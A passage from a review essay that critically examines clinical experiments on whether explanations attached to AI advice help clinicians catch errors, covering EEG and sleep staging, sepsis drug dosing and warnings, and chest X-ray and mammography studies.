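Alina Barnett, quoted by Kingery, says the display lets a medical professional either agree with the algorithm or "decide that the algorithm is off the mark". The paper does not test this, because it gives no separate results for samples that the model got wrong, and overall accuracy does not show how often readers rejected the model's errors. For example, if the model was right on 80 of the 100 samples and its errors were independent of the readers', readers who are right 47% of the time alone could reach 71% by accepting 57% of the model's corrections and keeping all their own right answers. They could also reach 71% by accepting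 79% of its corrections and giving up every right answer that it contradicted.

Agreement between readers also rose, from a kappa of 0.35 to 0.54. People who follow the same model will agree more often whether or not it is right, so the increase is weak evidence of better judgement.

### Whether the matches look alike

A prototype can help a reader check the model only if the reader can see the resemblance. In *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs*, Tang, Donnelly and colleagues (2025) tested this for a related task, spotting the brief discharges between seizures that indicate epilepsy. The team included several of the researchers behind ProtoPMed-EEG. Five specialists ranked four possible matches for each of 100 EEGs, without knowing how the researchers had chosen them. Three matches came from different models, and the fourth was a random EEG with the same label.

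The specialists ranked the match from a standard prototype network first only 5% of the time, half as often as the random EEG. Yet that network classified 80% of recordings correctly, almost as many as the best model in the study. It was interpretable in the sense that it based its output on the similarities it showed, but the specialists could not see those similarities in the traces.

Tang and colleagues' own model compares a new EEG with every training recording and averages the experts' votes on the ten closest. Its similarity measure also includes the size and frequency of the waves in each channel. Specialists ranked its match first 47% of the time. Removing the wave measures and channel weighting barely changed the model's accuracy, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not notice that the matches had become less convincing. The study did not test whether better matches improve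 diagnosis.

In *Reasoning Visualization for Critical Care EEG Classification with Prototypical Part Networks*, Bingo, Yano and colleagues evaluated a prototype-based model for intensive care using computed scores, without involving clinicians. None of the recordings they checked reached a similarity of 0.6 with any prototype of its correct class, so the closest match shown on a screen may not closely resemble the recording.

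### Sleep staging with an advice-only condition

*A Clinical Decision Support System for Sleep Staging Tasks With Explanations* (Hwang and colleagues, 2022) includes the comparison that Barnett and colleagues' study lacks. In sleep staging, a technician divides a night's recording into 30-second epochs and labels each one as wakefulness, REM sleep or one of three stages of non-REM sleep (N1 to N3).

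The researchers began by interviewing ten technicians. Two had never used automatic staging software, and the others preferred to delete its predictions and score everything themselves. Five of the ten named the lack of explanations as the main barrier. Eight wanted explanations based on the EEG patterns in their scoring manual, so that they could check whether the software had found the right ones.

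One technician then thought aloud while scoring in weekly sessions over a month, and helped design the display over the next two months. For N2, the technician looked for particular wave shapes called sleep spindles and K-complexes. For N3, the technician estimated whether slow delta waves filled more than 20% of the epoch. To distinguish wakefulness from N1, the technician judged whether the alpha waves had shrunk.

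The researchers built the display from a neural network whose filters respond to such shapes. They first cleaned up the filters with the technician's help. Boxes mark spindles and K-complexes, green blocks mark delta waves, and a shaded surface shows the strength of alpha waves. Pink highlights show a gradient-based heatmap. To keep the screen simple, the display shows only patterns that belong to the predicted stage.

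The other nine technicians scored one set of recordings with the AI's predictions alone and with predictions plus explanations. They scored a different set with no AI and with the full tool. Hwang and colleagues measured accuracy with macro-F1, which scores each sleep stage on both missed epochs and epochs wrongly assigned to it, then averages the stages, with 100 as a perfect score.

| Comparison | Without explanations | With explanations | P value |
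|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice in both conditions, all technicians | 60.22 | 61.31 | 0.09 |
| AI advice in both conditions, under five years' experience | 56.75 | 60.59 | 0.05 |
| AI advice in both conditions, isolated epochs only | 46.55 | 50.28 | 0.03 |
| No AI compared with the full tool, all technicians | 43.23 | 68.04 | 0.004 |

The full tool raised the score by about 25 points, but adding explanations to the advice raised it by only about 1. The two comparisons used different recordings, so subtracting one figure from the other would give only an approximate result.

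The result for less experienced technicians is more promising, but it is based on four people. The paper's discussion also gives P values (0.17 for all technicians and 0.02 for the less experienced) that differ from those in its results section, so the borderline findings deserve little weight. Agreement between technicians followed the same pattern as accuracy. Kappa rose from 0.57 to 0.60 when explanations were added to the advice, and from 0.35 to 0.77 when technicians used the full tool instead of scoring unaided.

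Hwang and colleagues also examined the 121 of 392 epochs that the AI labelled wrongly. They had expected a wrong prediction to come with a visibly wrong explanation, which would make the error easier to catch, but technicians caught 28.5% of the errors both with and without explanations. The researchers concluded that the explanations made predictions more convincing but did not help technicians spot the doubtful ones. The design may have contributed, because a technician viewing an epoch wrongly labelled N2 would see boxes around possible spindles and no evidence for any other stage.

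The interviews contain one example of an explanation helping a technician check for AI errors. The technician noticed that the AI sometimes mistook sweat artefacts for delta waves, and from then on checked the marked waves whenever it predicted N3. The marks helped because the technician could recognise both by eye. Any such benefit was too small or too rare to raise the overall rate at which technicians caught errors.

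### Whose labels count as correct

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared AI advice with and without explanations for intensive care EEG. The closest is *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025), in which eight professional scorers marked arousals, brief disruptions of sleep visible on the EEG. In two of the conditions, they scored a recording alone and then revised their scoring using the AI's suggestions, with explanations in one condition and without them in the other. The explained version showed which signals and moments had mattered, but also the AI's confidence over time and its threshold for reporting an arousal. Any added benefit of the explained version could therefore have come from the confidence values alone.

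The abstract reports that AI suggestions with explanations improved performance at this revision stage by about 30% over suggestions without them. The study measured performance against the hospital labels used to train the AI, so scorers who accepted more of its suggestions would tend to perform better. The two conditions also used recordings from different patients, and one recording may have been easier to correct than the other.

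Kraft and colleagues also built a second standard by combining the hospital labels with the scorers' unaided marks. Because agreement was poor (a kappa of about 0.1), they weighted each person's marks by estimated reliability. By this standard, the scorers' average F1 was 0.57 both before and after they saw the AI's suggestions. With the suggestions, they found more of the true arousals (84% instead of 69%), but a smaller share of their marks was correct (44% instead of 51%). The test is slightly biased against the AI, because the scorers' unaided marks helped define the standard.

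Scorers generally added more arousals after seeing AI suggestions with explanations than after seeing suggestions without them, and they seldom deleted their own marks. Kraft and colleagues conclude that, on average, the scorers could not reliably tell the AI's correct suggestions from its incorrect ones. One scorer accepted so many suggestions that their false marks rose from 156 to 236.

The chart of influential signals ranked breathing movements and pulse highest, although scoring guidelines require an arousal to be visible on the EEG. A scorer might have taken this as a reason to distrust the model. But the explanation method compared each signal with random noise, and Kraft and colleagues acknowledge that this could distort the results for some channels. The chart may therefore have misrepresented a model that was using the EEG properly. Seven of the eight scorers said they would adopt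 the system with minor changes or none.

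## Intensive care: drug dosing and sepsis warnings

In the EEG and sleep studies, researchers scored clinicians against expert labels, even when the experts disagreed. Many decisions in intensive care have no such label. Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, contributes to about one in five deaths worldwide, according to *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026). Doctors raise the patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluid, which fills the blood vessels, and with vasopressors such as noradrenaline, which narrow them. Too much fluid can build up in the lungs, and vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm. Guidelines advise starting with fluid, typically 30 ml per kilogram of body weight, and adding a vasopressor if the pressure stays low. The guidelines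 leave room for judgement, so researchers have built models from records of how thousands of past patients fared on different doses.

### What the AI Clinician recommends

The best-known model of this kind is the AI Clinician, published in 2018, which recommends doses of fluid and vasopressor. It uses reinforcement learning, a method for choosing a series of actions that leads to a good final result. Its developers trained it on the records of 17,083 patients with sepsis in Boston (described in Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*). They divided each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and used more than 40 measurements to sort the blocks into 750 groups, called states. In each state, the model can choose among 25 actions, which combine five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor.

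The model estimates a value for each action a in each state s. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the value is

Q(s, a) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

P(s′ | s, a) is the share of past patients in state s who moved to state s′ after action a, and V(s′) is the value of the best action in s′. Survival counts as +100 and death as −100, so a value of 80 corresponds to a 90% chance of survival. The model recommends the action with the highest value.

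These values depend on what doctors happened to do. If doctors gave more noradrenaline to the sicker patients within a state, the drug could look harmful when it was not. Researchers also cannot observe what would have happened if doctors had followed the model, so they estimate it by averaging past patients' outcomes, giving more weight to patients whose doctors acted as the model would have. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, note that biases in this method may be one reason the model's advice often differs from doctors' best understanding. Hospitals have not adopted any model that recommends sepsis treatment, according to Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a study of other kinds of information AI could offer in these decisions.

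### Explaining the state instead of the dose

Two research teams added explanations to the AI Clinician's advice and tested them on clinicians. Both teams' lists of influential measurements explained why the model had assigned the patient to a particular state, but not why patients in that state should get the recommended dose.

Nagendran and colleagues ranked the measurements by how close the patient's values were to the average for the state the model chose, and showed the top five. If a patient's blood sodium matches that average exactly, sodium heads the list, even though hundreds of other states may have nearly the same average. The match does little to explain why the model chose this state, and it is irrelevant to whether the patient needs noradrenaline. Several doctors said the listed measurements did not seem physiologically plausible.

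Sivaraman and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician with newer records from 18,143 patients. For each of the 750 states, they trained a second model to predict whether a patient belonged to it, and used Shapley values to rank the measurements that influenced its predictions. They preferred this combination partly because its charts looked more clinically sensible than those from other methods, but that does not show that the charts were more faithful to the original model, which had assigned the states differently.

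The other display, a bar chart, came closer to explaining the dose. It showed the estimated values of five possible treatments, with colours indicating how often doctors had given each one to similar patients. Clinicians could see whether the recommended treatment was far better than the alternatives or only slightly better, and whether the estimate came from many patients or few.

### Eighty-six doctors and two drugs

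Nagendran and colleagues recruited 86 intensive care doctors with a median of 11 years' clinical experience. Each doctor worked through 16 cases on a computer, the first four for practice, and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour. In the main part of the experiment, the doctors saw a patient's data either alone or with one of three additions: the range of doses that other doctors had given to similar patients, the AI's recommended doses, or the recommended doses with the list of five measurements. Different doctors saw the same patient in different conditions, so the researchers could compare the doses chosen for that patient.

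| Shown with the patient's data | Average shift in fluid dose (ml/h) | Average shift in vasopressor dose (mcg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI advice | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI advice with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

Each shift is relative to the doctors who saw only the data. The advice changed prescriptions for both drugs by a statistically significant amount, and adding the explanation made almost no difference.

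The researchers counted a change in either direction as positive, so chance differences between groups of doctors increase the average shifts. For example, seeing other doctors' doses shifted fluid doses by 70 ml/h on average, but the effect was far from statistically significant (p = 0.87). The 90 ml/h shift for AI advice probably also includes some chance variation.

The difference between 90 and 85 is also imprecise. If the reported standard deviations describe the spread across the 24 patients, the margin of error is about 40 ml/h either way. The explanation might have reduced the shift by half or increased it by more than a third. The study rules out a large effect of this explanation beyond that of the advice, but not a moderate one.

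Nagendran and colleagues suggest several reasons for the small effect. The advice alone may already have persuaded every doctor open to persuasion, the list may have been too basic, or the doctors may have settled early into a habit of using or ignoring it. They spent 79 seconds on a case with advice alone and 83 seconds with the explanation, a difference that could be due to chance. This fits the idea that few of them studied the list closely.

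The experiment did not classify the recommendations as good or bad, so even a large shift would not have shown a benefit. The same group took up this problem in its next experiment.

### Unsafe advice on a simulated ward

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 38 physicians in a mock intensive care room, which had a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. A companion paper, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), covers the 19 of these physicians whose eye-tracking glasses gave usable data, so the two papers count as one experiment.

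Each physician examined six patients with sepsis, prescribed doses for the next hour, saw the AI's recommendation on a large screen, and then prescribed again. The researchers had invented the recommendations. Four were safe, and the other two were unsafe because they gave far too much or too little of a drug. One unsafe recommendation was a steep increase in vasopressor for a patient who had infected, leaking heart valves and already high blood pressure. The physicians knew only that the AI had done well on past records and that nobody had yet tested it on current patients.

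After each case, the researchers asked whether the physician would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out automatically. Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. In about 13 of the 76 unsafe cases, the physician would have let a dangerous dose go ahead. In some of these, the physician had asked for a senior colleague's opinion, which would probably have prevented the harm. Counting those cases as stopped raises the figure from 83% to 92%. The abstract compares this 92% with the 29% for safe recommendations, but the 29% does not include requests for help.

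Junior physicians stopped unsafe advice about as often as senior ones (79% and 83%), but they asked for a second opinion far more often (70% and 28%). Requests for help rose from 40% before the physicians saw any advice to 57% after unsafe advice. A hospital would lose part of this protection against errors if its junior physicians worked at night with no senior colleague available.

The nurse also followed a script to try to persuade each physician to accept one of the unsafe recommendations. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, accepted a dose they had just decided to stop.

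Physicians can stop a dangerous dose and still be influenced by the advice. They changed their own prescriptions in 105 of the 228 cases. Festor and colleagues measured the weight of advice, which is how far a doctor moves from the first dose towards the advised dose, as a share of the gap between them. They found no significant difference between safe and unsafe recommendations. If physicians generally moved towards the advice, the combined averages from the two papers suggest that they closed about a fifth of the gap in vasopressor dose for both safe and unsafe recommendations.

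Moving a fifth of the way toward a dangerous dose can be a large change. Suppose a physician plans to give 0.10 micrograms of noradrenaline per kilogram per minute, the AI recommends 0.48, and she settles on 0.18. The main result counts her as having caught the error because she would stop the AI's dose if asked, but her patient would get 80% more of the drug than she had planned. In at least one scenario, the physicians who changed their doses most were also those who asked for help, so a senior colleague might have corrected some of these changes.

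The screen showed four explanations beside every recommendation. One described in words how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, according to the model. The other three showed the predicted change in the risk of death, the five most important measurements, and the three past patients who had most influenced the model. If the physicians used these explanations to catch errors, they should have looked at them more when the advice was unsafe.

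Physicians looked at the screen more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the eye holds still on one place) compared with 704 for safe advice. Most of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 for unsafe advice and 75 for safe advice. This increase of about a quarter was not statistically significant, but Nagendran and colleagues calculate that 19 physicians were too few to detect a real difference. The data therefore do not show that physicians ignored the explanations when the advice was unsafe.

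The study's design is a bigger problem than its small sample. For each patient, the researchers showed the same explanations with the safe recommendation as with the unsafe one. They did this to keep the experiment simple, and they list it as a limitation. Reading the explanations carefully could not have helped a physician recognize a dangerous dose, except perhaps by showing that they did not match the recommended dose. The experiment therefore could not test whether a faithful explanation of an unsafe recommendation would help physicians recognize the danger. It also had no condition in which physicians saw recommendations without explanations, so the 83% could have been higher or lower without them.

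The physicians did not look back at the chart or the monitor significantly more after unsafe advice either. They had already examined the patient and chosen a dose, and probably recognised the dangerous recommendations by how far these were from their own choice. This comparison would work less well for advice that is only moderately wrong. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that the extreme doses in their study may have made the physicians look better at catching errors than they would be in practice.

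### Accepting part of the advice

Doctors can respond to a recommendation for two drugs in more ways than accepting or rejecting it. Sivaraman and colleagues asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while treating four patients from hospital records. The researchers chose patients for whom the AI's advice differed from what most doctors had done. The clinicians treated the first patient without AI and the second with a written recommendation alone. For the third, they also saw the chart of influential measurements, and for the fourth, the chart of alternative treatments. They could start or increase each treatment, reduce or stop it, or leave it unchanged.

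Clinicians chose the same combination as the AI about 42% of the time (10 of 24 decisions) in each of the three AI conditions, compared with 33% (8 of 24) when they had not seen its advice. Explanations had no visible effect on agreement, but the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way, so the study could easily have missed an effect.

Recordings of the clinicians' reasoning showed four responses to the AI. Seven clinicians ignored it in every decision. Three others either accepted its whole recommendation or decided for themselves, depending on how sure they felt, and two accepted at least part of it every time. The remaining 12 did what the researchers call negotiating. In 14 of their 36 decisions with AI, they followed the advice for one treatment but not the other. One clinician agreed to start a vasopressor, then noticed that the patient had received no fluid and added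 some. Others accepted both treatments but wanted to give the fluid first and wait an hour or two.

Explanations influenced some of these decisions, but they did not always help. One clinician rejected the AI's advice because she could not see why a low level of urea in the blood should favor fluids over vasopressors. The chart listed urea because it had helped to determine which state the patient was grouped into, but the clinician took it as a reason for the treatment. This mistake is easy to make when the chart appears directly beside the recommended dose.

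Another clinician chose to give fluids instead of restarting vasopressors because the chart of alternative treatments showed that very few doctors had given vasopressors to similar patients. The researchers could have shown this evidence of other doctors' habits without any AI. Some participants distrusted the chart because it reflected those habits, and worried that it would steer inexperienced colleagues towards common mistakes.

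Clinicians also rejected advice for reasons that no explanation could have resolved. Eleven of the 24 said they would next examine the patient, for instance by raising the legs to see whether more blood returning to the heart improved the circulation. The AI had no access to such tests. Its doses also looked strange, because its developers had divided past fluid doses into five equally common levels, and most four-hour blocks involved little fluid. The middle level was 75 ml over four hours, which one clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her".

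In their later experiment, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues tested whether partial acceptance leads to better decisions. They asked five sepsis experts to rate every possible treatment for six complex cases. These ratings gave them a standard for judging doses, which the earlier experiments on explanations lacked. They then asked 228 American critical care physicians to treat the same cases. Each physician saw one of three kinds of advice, but treated one randomly chosen case without any.

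| Advice shown | Optimal decisions | Optimal decisions if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | Not applicable |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did much better than they would have by always following it. Their advantage over unaided physicians was not statistically significant (p = 0.077), although they did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. Seeing the recommendation made them more likely to choose exactly that treatment, by about the same amount whether it was good or poor. But when it was poor, they tended to choose a neighbouring treatment, such as the same vasopressor dose with more fluid, which was often optimal.

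None of the conditions tested an explanation, but the result affects how researchers should test one. Counting accepted and rejected recommendations would have missed the adjustments that improved these decisions. An explanation could improve care by helping doctors see which half of a recommendation to keep, even if it didn't change how many good or bad recommendations they accepted.

The choice of complex cases also matters. On the records of 6,928 patients, the model's recommendations scored better overall than the treating doctors' decisions, but this advantage disappeared in patients with abnormal signs in several organ systems. Doctors are most likely to want help with these patients, so a doctor who had learned to trust the model on routine cases would rely on it heavily here, even though it was least dependable for them.

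### Ratings and behaviour in the dosing studies

Clinicians' opinions of explanations did not match their behaviour in any of the three experiments that showed explanations with dosing advice. Sivaraman and colleagues' participants rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when they saw the chart of influential measurements than when they saw only the written recommendation. They also rated its effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher, but they did not agree with it more often.

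Every clinician saw the conditions in the same order, so some of the higher ratings may reflect growing familiarity with the AI. The gain in confidence came from a question about how the AI had affected the clinicians' confidence, but their reported confidence in the treatment they had chosen did not differ significantly between conditions. They rated cases as harder when they saw the chart of alternative treatments than when they worked without AI, possibly because the chart gave them more to consider.

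The 86 doctors in Nagendran and colleagues' dosing experiment rated the explanations about 2 out of 5. Doctors who gave higher ratings did not choose doses closer to the AI's than those who gave lower ratings. The researchers conclude that ratings may be a poor way to judge explanations.

That conclusion is reasonable, but closeness to the AI's dose is an imperfect test of it. A doctor might rate an explanation highly because it helped her see that the recommendation was poor, and then choose a dose further from the AI's. Her rating would be accurate, but the comparison would show a mismatch. Distinguishing her from a doctor who rated the explanation highly and ignored it would require expert judgments of which doses were good or bad.

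Physicians on the simulated ward liked their four explanations better, rating them 3.2 overall on a scale from 0 to 4. The examples of past patients scored lowest, at 1.4. None of the ratings correlated with how often physicians looked at that explanation. This measure of behaviour also has a weakness, since a clear chart may need only one glance while a confusing paragraph needs many. But the experiment provides no evidence that the explanations helped physicians catch unsafe advice, although a developer who saw only the 3.2 rating could easily conclude that they did.

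### Warnings that are sometimes wrong

Sepsis warnings are easier to score than doses because whether a patient has or develops sepsis has a yes-or-no answer. In *Comparing Explanatory and Exploratory Explainable User Interfaces for AI-Supported Clinical Decision-Making* (Fredriksdotter, Kuratomi Hernandez and Quintero, 2026), a study accepted for publication in October 2026, 17 clinicians assessed patients' risk of sepsis with two versions of a prediction system. One version gave a fixed summary of the most important measurements with a written interpretation. The other let clinicians explore the prediction interactively. They assessed three patients with each version, and the AI was wrong about one of the three, either raising a false alarm or missing a case.

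After seeing the AI's output, the clinicians made 37 of 51 decisions correctly (72.5%) with the fixed summary and 38 of 51 (74.5%) with the interactive version. They moved towards the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so their accuracy rose on the cases it got right and fell on the others. The largest fall was 40 percentage points, on false alarms in the interactive version, though with so few clinicians this probably reflects only a few people.

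Fredriksdotter and colleagues found automation bias in four of the 17 clinicians (24%) with the fixed summary and in five (29%) with the interactive version. Clinicians always saw the prediction and its explanation together, so the prediction alone might have misled as many of them, or more.

Comparing the two versions gives some evidence on how the form of an explanation affects decisions. Eleven clinicians resisted the wrong prediction with the fixed summary and eight with the interactive version. The entire difference came from clinicians with less intensive care experience.

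| Clinicians | Resisted the wrong prediction, fixed summary | Resisted the wrong prediction, interactive version |
|---|---|---|
| With intensive care experience | 86% | 86% |
| With less experience | 50% | 20% |
| All 17 | 65% | 47% |

The percentages are consistent with a group of seven experienced clinicians and ten less experienced ones. If those were the group sizes, the fall from 50% to 20% is a difference of only three people. Each clinician saw only one wrong prediction per version, and the researchers did not test whether the effect of experience was statistically significant. The pattern is worth testing in a larger study, but it is too weak to show that interactive explanations mislead novices.

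One plausible reason is that a clinician who has spent several minutes exploring a prediction may feel that she has checked it, even if she lacks the experience to recognise what is wrong. The interactive version took longer and demanded more mental effort, and clinicians' average confidence rose from 3.29 to 3.67 after they used it, without a matching gain in accuracy. The fixed summary was easier to use, and more clinicians in this study resisted the error with it than with the interactive version.

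The gap between experienced and inexperienced clinicians in the sepsis study looks different from the one on the simulated ward, where junior physicians stopped unsafe advice almost as often as senior ones. Differences in the tasks and participants could explain this. The unsafe doses on the ward were extreme, and all the participants there were intensive care physicians. The sepsis study also included nurses, paramedics and other staff, some of whom may have had no strong view of their own to weigh against the prediction.

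### Explanations that clinicians understand and like

Several studies from 2026 examined whether clinicians could read an explanation or what they thought of it. In *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026) added Shapley values to a tool authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The tool was probably the Sepsis ImmunoScore, which *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction* (2024) describes as the first AI software for sepsis to receive FDA authorisation. According to MedTech Dive, the ImmunoScore uses 22 measurements, including breathing rate, blood pressure and white blood cell count, to estimate the risk that a patient has sepsis or will develop it within 24 hours.

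In the study, 30 clinicians, half of them nurses, each looked at eight real cases. They interpreted the Shapley values correctly in 235 of 240 assessments. In all 240, they said the values helped them understand better how the algorithm reached its result, and all 30 preferred the display with the values.

This is good evidence that clinicians can read a ranked list of measurements, one condition for an explanation to improve a decision. A nurse who knows that steroids have raised a patient's white cell count, for example, could discount a warning that rests mainly on that count. But Watson and colleagues did not measure whether clinicians made such connections or changed any decision because of them. Participants also studied the values at the researchers' request, not while making a decision.

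Physicians and nurses prefer different amounts of detail, which complicates the design of a single display. *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* (Jung, Zerlik and colleagues, 2026) reports how four resident physicians and four intensive care nurses responded to a prototype for ventilator advice. The prototype's first level showed how certain the model was and warned of unusual input values. An optional second level listed the available measurements, their importance and a simplified set of rules. Both groups liked the first level. The physicians also found the second useful, but the nurses thought it too detailed. The warning about unusual values might help clinicians notice when the model is working from a faulty measurement, but the study collected opinions and did not test this.

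Clinicians may also see explanations that contradict each other, because explanation methods can rank the same measurements differently. In interviews for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units did an exercise on this problem. The researchers used a model that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, when a patient will trigger a hospital's early warning system. For each of two patients, participants saw the top three factors from each of two explanation methods.

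For one patient, the first method gave the top rank to the vital sign that later triggered the alarm, while the second method did not list it. For the other patient, both methods included the right vital sign but ranked it differently. These conflicts did not greatly concern the participants as long as the alert was accurate. They would assess the patient anyway, and one senior doctor pointed out that different pieces of evidence can lead to the same conclusion.

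This attitude makes sense if the explanation is only a prompt to go and see the patient, but is less reassuring if the explanation is supposed to reveal errors. Twelve of the 14 participants said they trusted a tool more when it agreed with their thinking, and the researchers had deliberately chosen only correct alerts for the exercise. A clinician at the bedside does not yet know whether the alert is correct and may be using the explanation to find out.

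## When explanations help and when they mislead: evidence from medical images

Few of the ECG, EEG and intensive care experiments varied the quality of the explanation separately from the quality of the advice. For example, physicians on the simulated ward saw the same explanations beside safe and dangerous doses. Such experiments can show whether explanations change decisions, but they rarely show why they do. Studies of X-rays, mammograms and ultrasound scans have tested the reasons more directly, and some of them recruited hundreds of clinicians.

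### Good and bad explanations of right and wrong advice

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, asked 85 doctors and medical students to judge chest X-rays with an AI's help. They mainly wanted people trained to read chest X-rays but not specialised in radiology. Each participant judged 80 X-rays: 20 with the AI's advice alone, 20 with a heatmap added, 20 with a written explanation added, and 20 with both. The advice named one possible finding, such as pneumonia, and was wrong in 30% of cases. Grad-CAM produced the heatmaps, and a model trained on hospital radiology reports produced the written explanations.

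Three radiologists had already rated how much of each explanation was factually correct. Factual correctness differs from faithfulness, because a sentence can correctly describe a shadow at the base of the lung even if the model did not use the shadow. It also differs from the correctness of the advice, because the shadow may be real and the diagnosis still wrong.

Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the advice was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with written explanations than with heatmaps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both together. Written explanations made people more willing to accept the AI's answer, which reduced their accuracy when the answer was wrong and increased it somewhat when the answer was right.

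The researchers then split the explanations at the median rating into a better half and a worse half, which gives four kinds of case.

| | Better explanation | Worse explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Right advice** | Matched: a good reason to accept | Mismatched: a reason to doubt right advice |
| **Wrong advice** | Mismatched: support for an error | Matched: a clue that the advice is wrong |

In the matched cases, participants were 6.3 points more accurate with a heatmap and a written explanation together than with advice alone. Written explanations on their own did not improve accuracy. In the mismatched cases, accuracy fell by 4.9 points with heatmaps alone and by 3.9 with both, though the second drop was not quite statistically significant. Some of the study's effects were no longer significant after correction for the number of tests, but the gain from combined explanations in matched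 cases remained significant.

A doctor cannot use this table at the bedside, because she would have to know whether the advice was right before she could tell which kind of case she had. The result shows that participants treated a good explanation as a sign of good advice. This works only if the two usually go together, so the value of an explanation depends on how often the model gives good explanations for wrong advice. Kayser and colleagues chose their cases to cover the whole range of explanation quality, so a hospital would probably see a different mix of matched and mismatched cases.

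### Heatmaps beside wrong advice

A heatmap should expose wrong advice most easily when the model is biased, because the colour then falls on something irrelevant. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were to be causes.

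Each clinician diagnosed two patients without AI, three with a reasonably accurate model, and three with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned about half the clinicians to see heatmaps as well. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the biased models' heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

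| Change from unaided accuracy (73.0%) | Advice alone | Advice with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Biased advice lowered clinicians' accuracy far more than standard advice raised it, and heatmaps made little difference to either effect. With the biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps were 2.3 percentage points more accurate than those who did not (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Jabbour and colleagues conclude that explanations did not mitigate the harm. Their data do rule out a full reversal of the harm, but heatmaps could still have reversed more than half of it or made it worse.

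The study's headline finding for the standard model is a gain of 4.4 points with "predictions and model explanations". An advice-only group is needed to separate the effect of the explanations from that of the predictions. Advice alone accounts for 2.9 of those points, and the remaining 1.5 could easily be chance. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when the researchers added a SmoothGrad heatmap.

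Small or absent effects are common in this literature. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 experiments on image heatmaps, 47 of which included a condition without heatmaps. Of these, 55% reported some benefit, 70% some null result and 30% some harm. The percentages overlap because one experiment can produce all three results, and they don't measure the size of the effects.

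AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a mammography study that found an unusually large benefit. Filippo Pesapane's team in Milan asked six breast radiologists to read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart: first without AI, then with its advice, then with its advice and Grad-CAM heatmaps. The AI graded each mammogram on a scale like BI-RADS, which radiologists use to record how suspicious a finding is. In 30% of cases, the researchers secretly moved the AI's grade up or down by one category.

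When radiologists saw the altered grade before deciding, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36%) without heatmaps and in 32 of 180 (18%) with them. When they read the mammogram first, they changed a correct grade to the altered one in 34% of readings without heatmaps and 17% with them.

This is the best result for heatmaps in any of the medical image studies, but the design may have produced part of it. Heatmaps always came in the third round, when the radiologists had already seen each mammogram twice. More importantly, the researchers altered the grades but apparently left the heatmaps alone. A radiologist might have seen strong colour over a lump that was graded harmless and suspected a mistake. A real model that misjudged the lump would produce a heatmap that matched the error. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, the wrong advice and its heatmap came from the same biased model, and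 the benefit was small at best.

### Persuasion

People may accept advice more readily when it comes with a reason, good or bad. If so, explanations would increase agreement with both right and wrong advice, and bad explanations would do this almost as much as good ones.

The written explanations in Kayser and colleagues' study came close to this pattern. Participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when they saw written explanations alone, compared with an average of 63.8% otherwise. The factual accuracy of an explanation mattered less for text than for heatmaps. When the AI gave correct advice with one of the worse explanations, participants were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with heatmaps, because they were more willing to overlook faults in the text.

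Participants also liked the written explanations most. The same network produced all the advice, but the researchers had told participants that each condition used a different AI model. Participants estimated that the model with heatmaps was on average 17% less accurate than the one with written explanations. Kayser and colleagues suggest that written language seems more human or more assertive than a coloured image, which would lead people to trust it too much.

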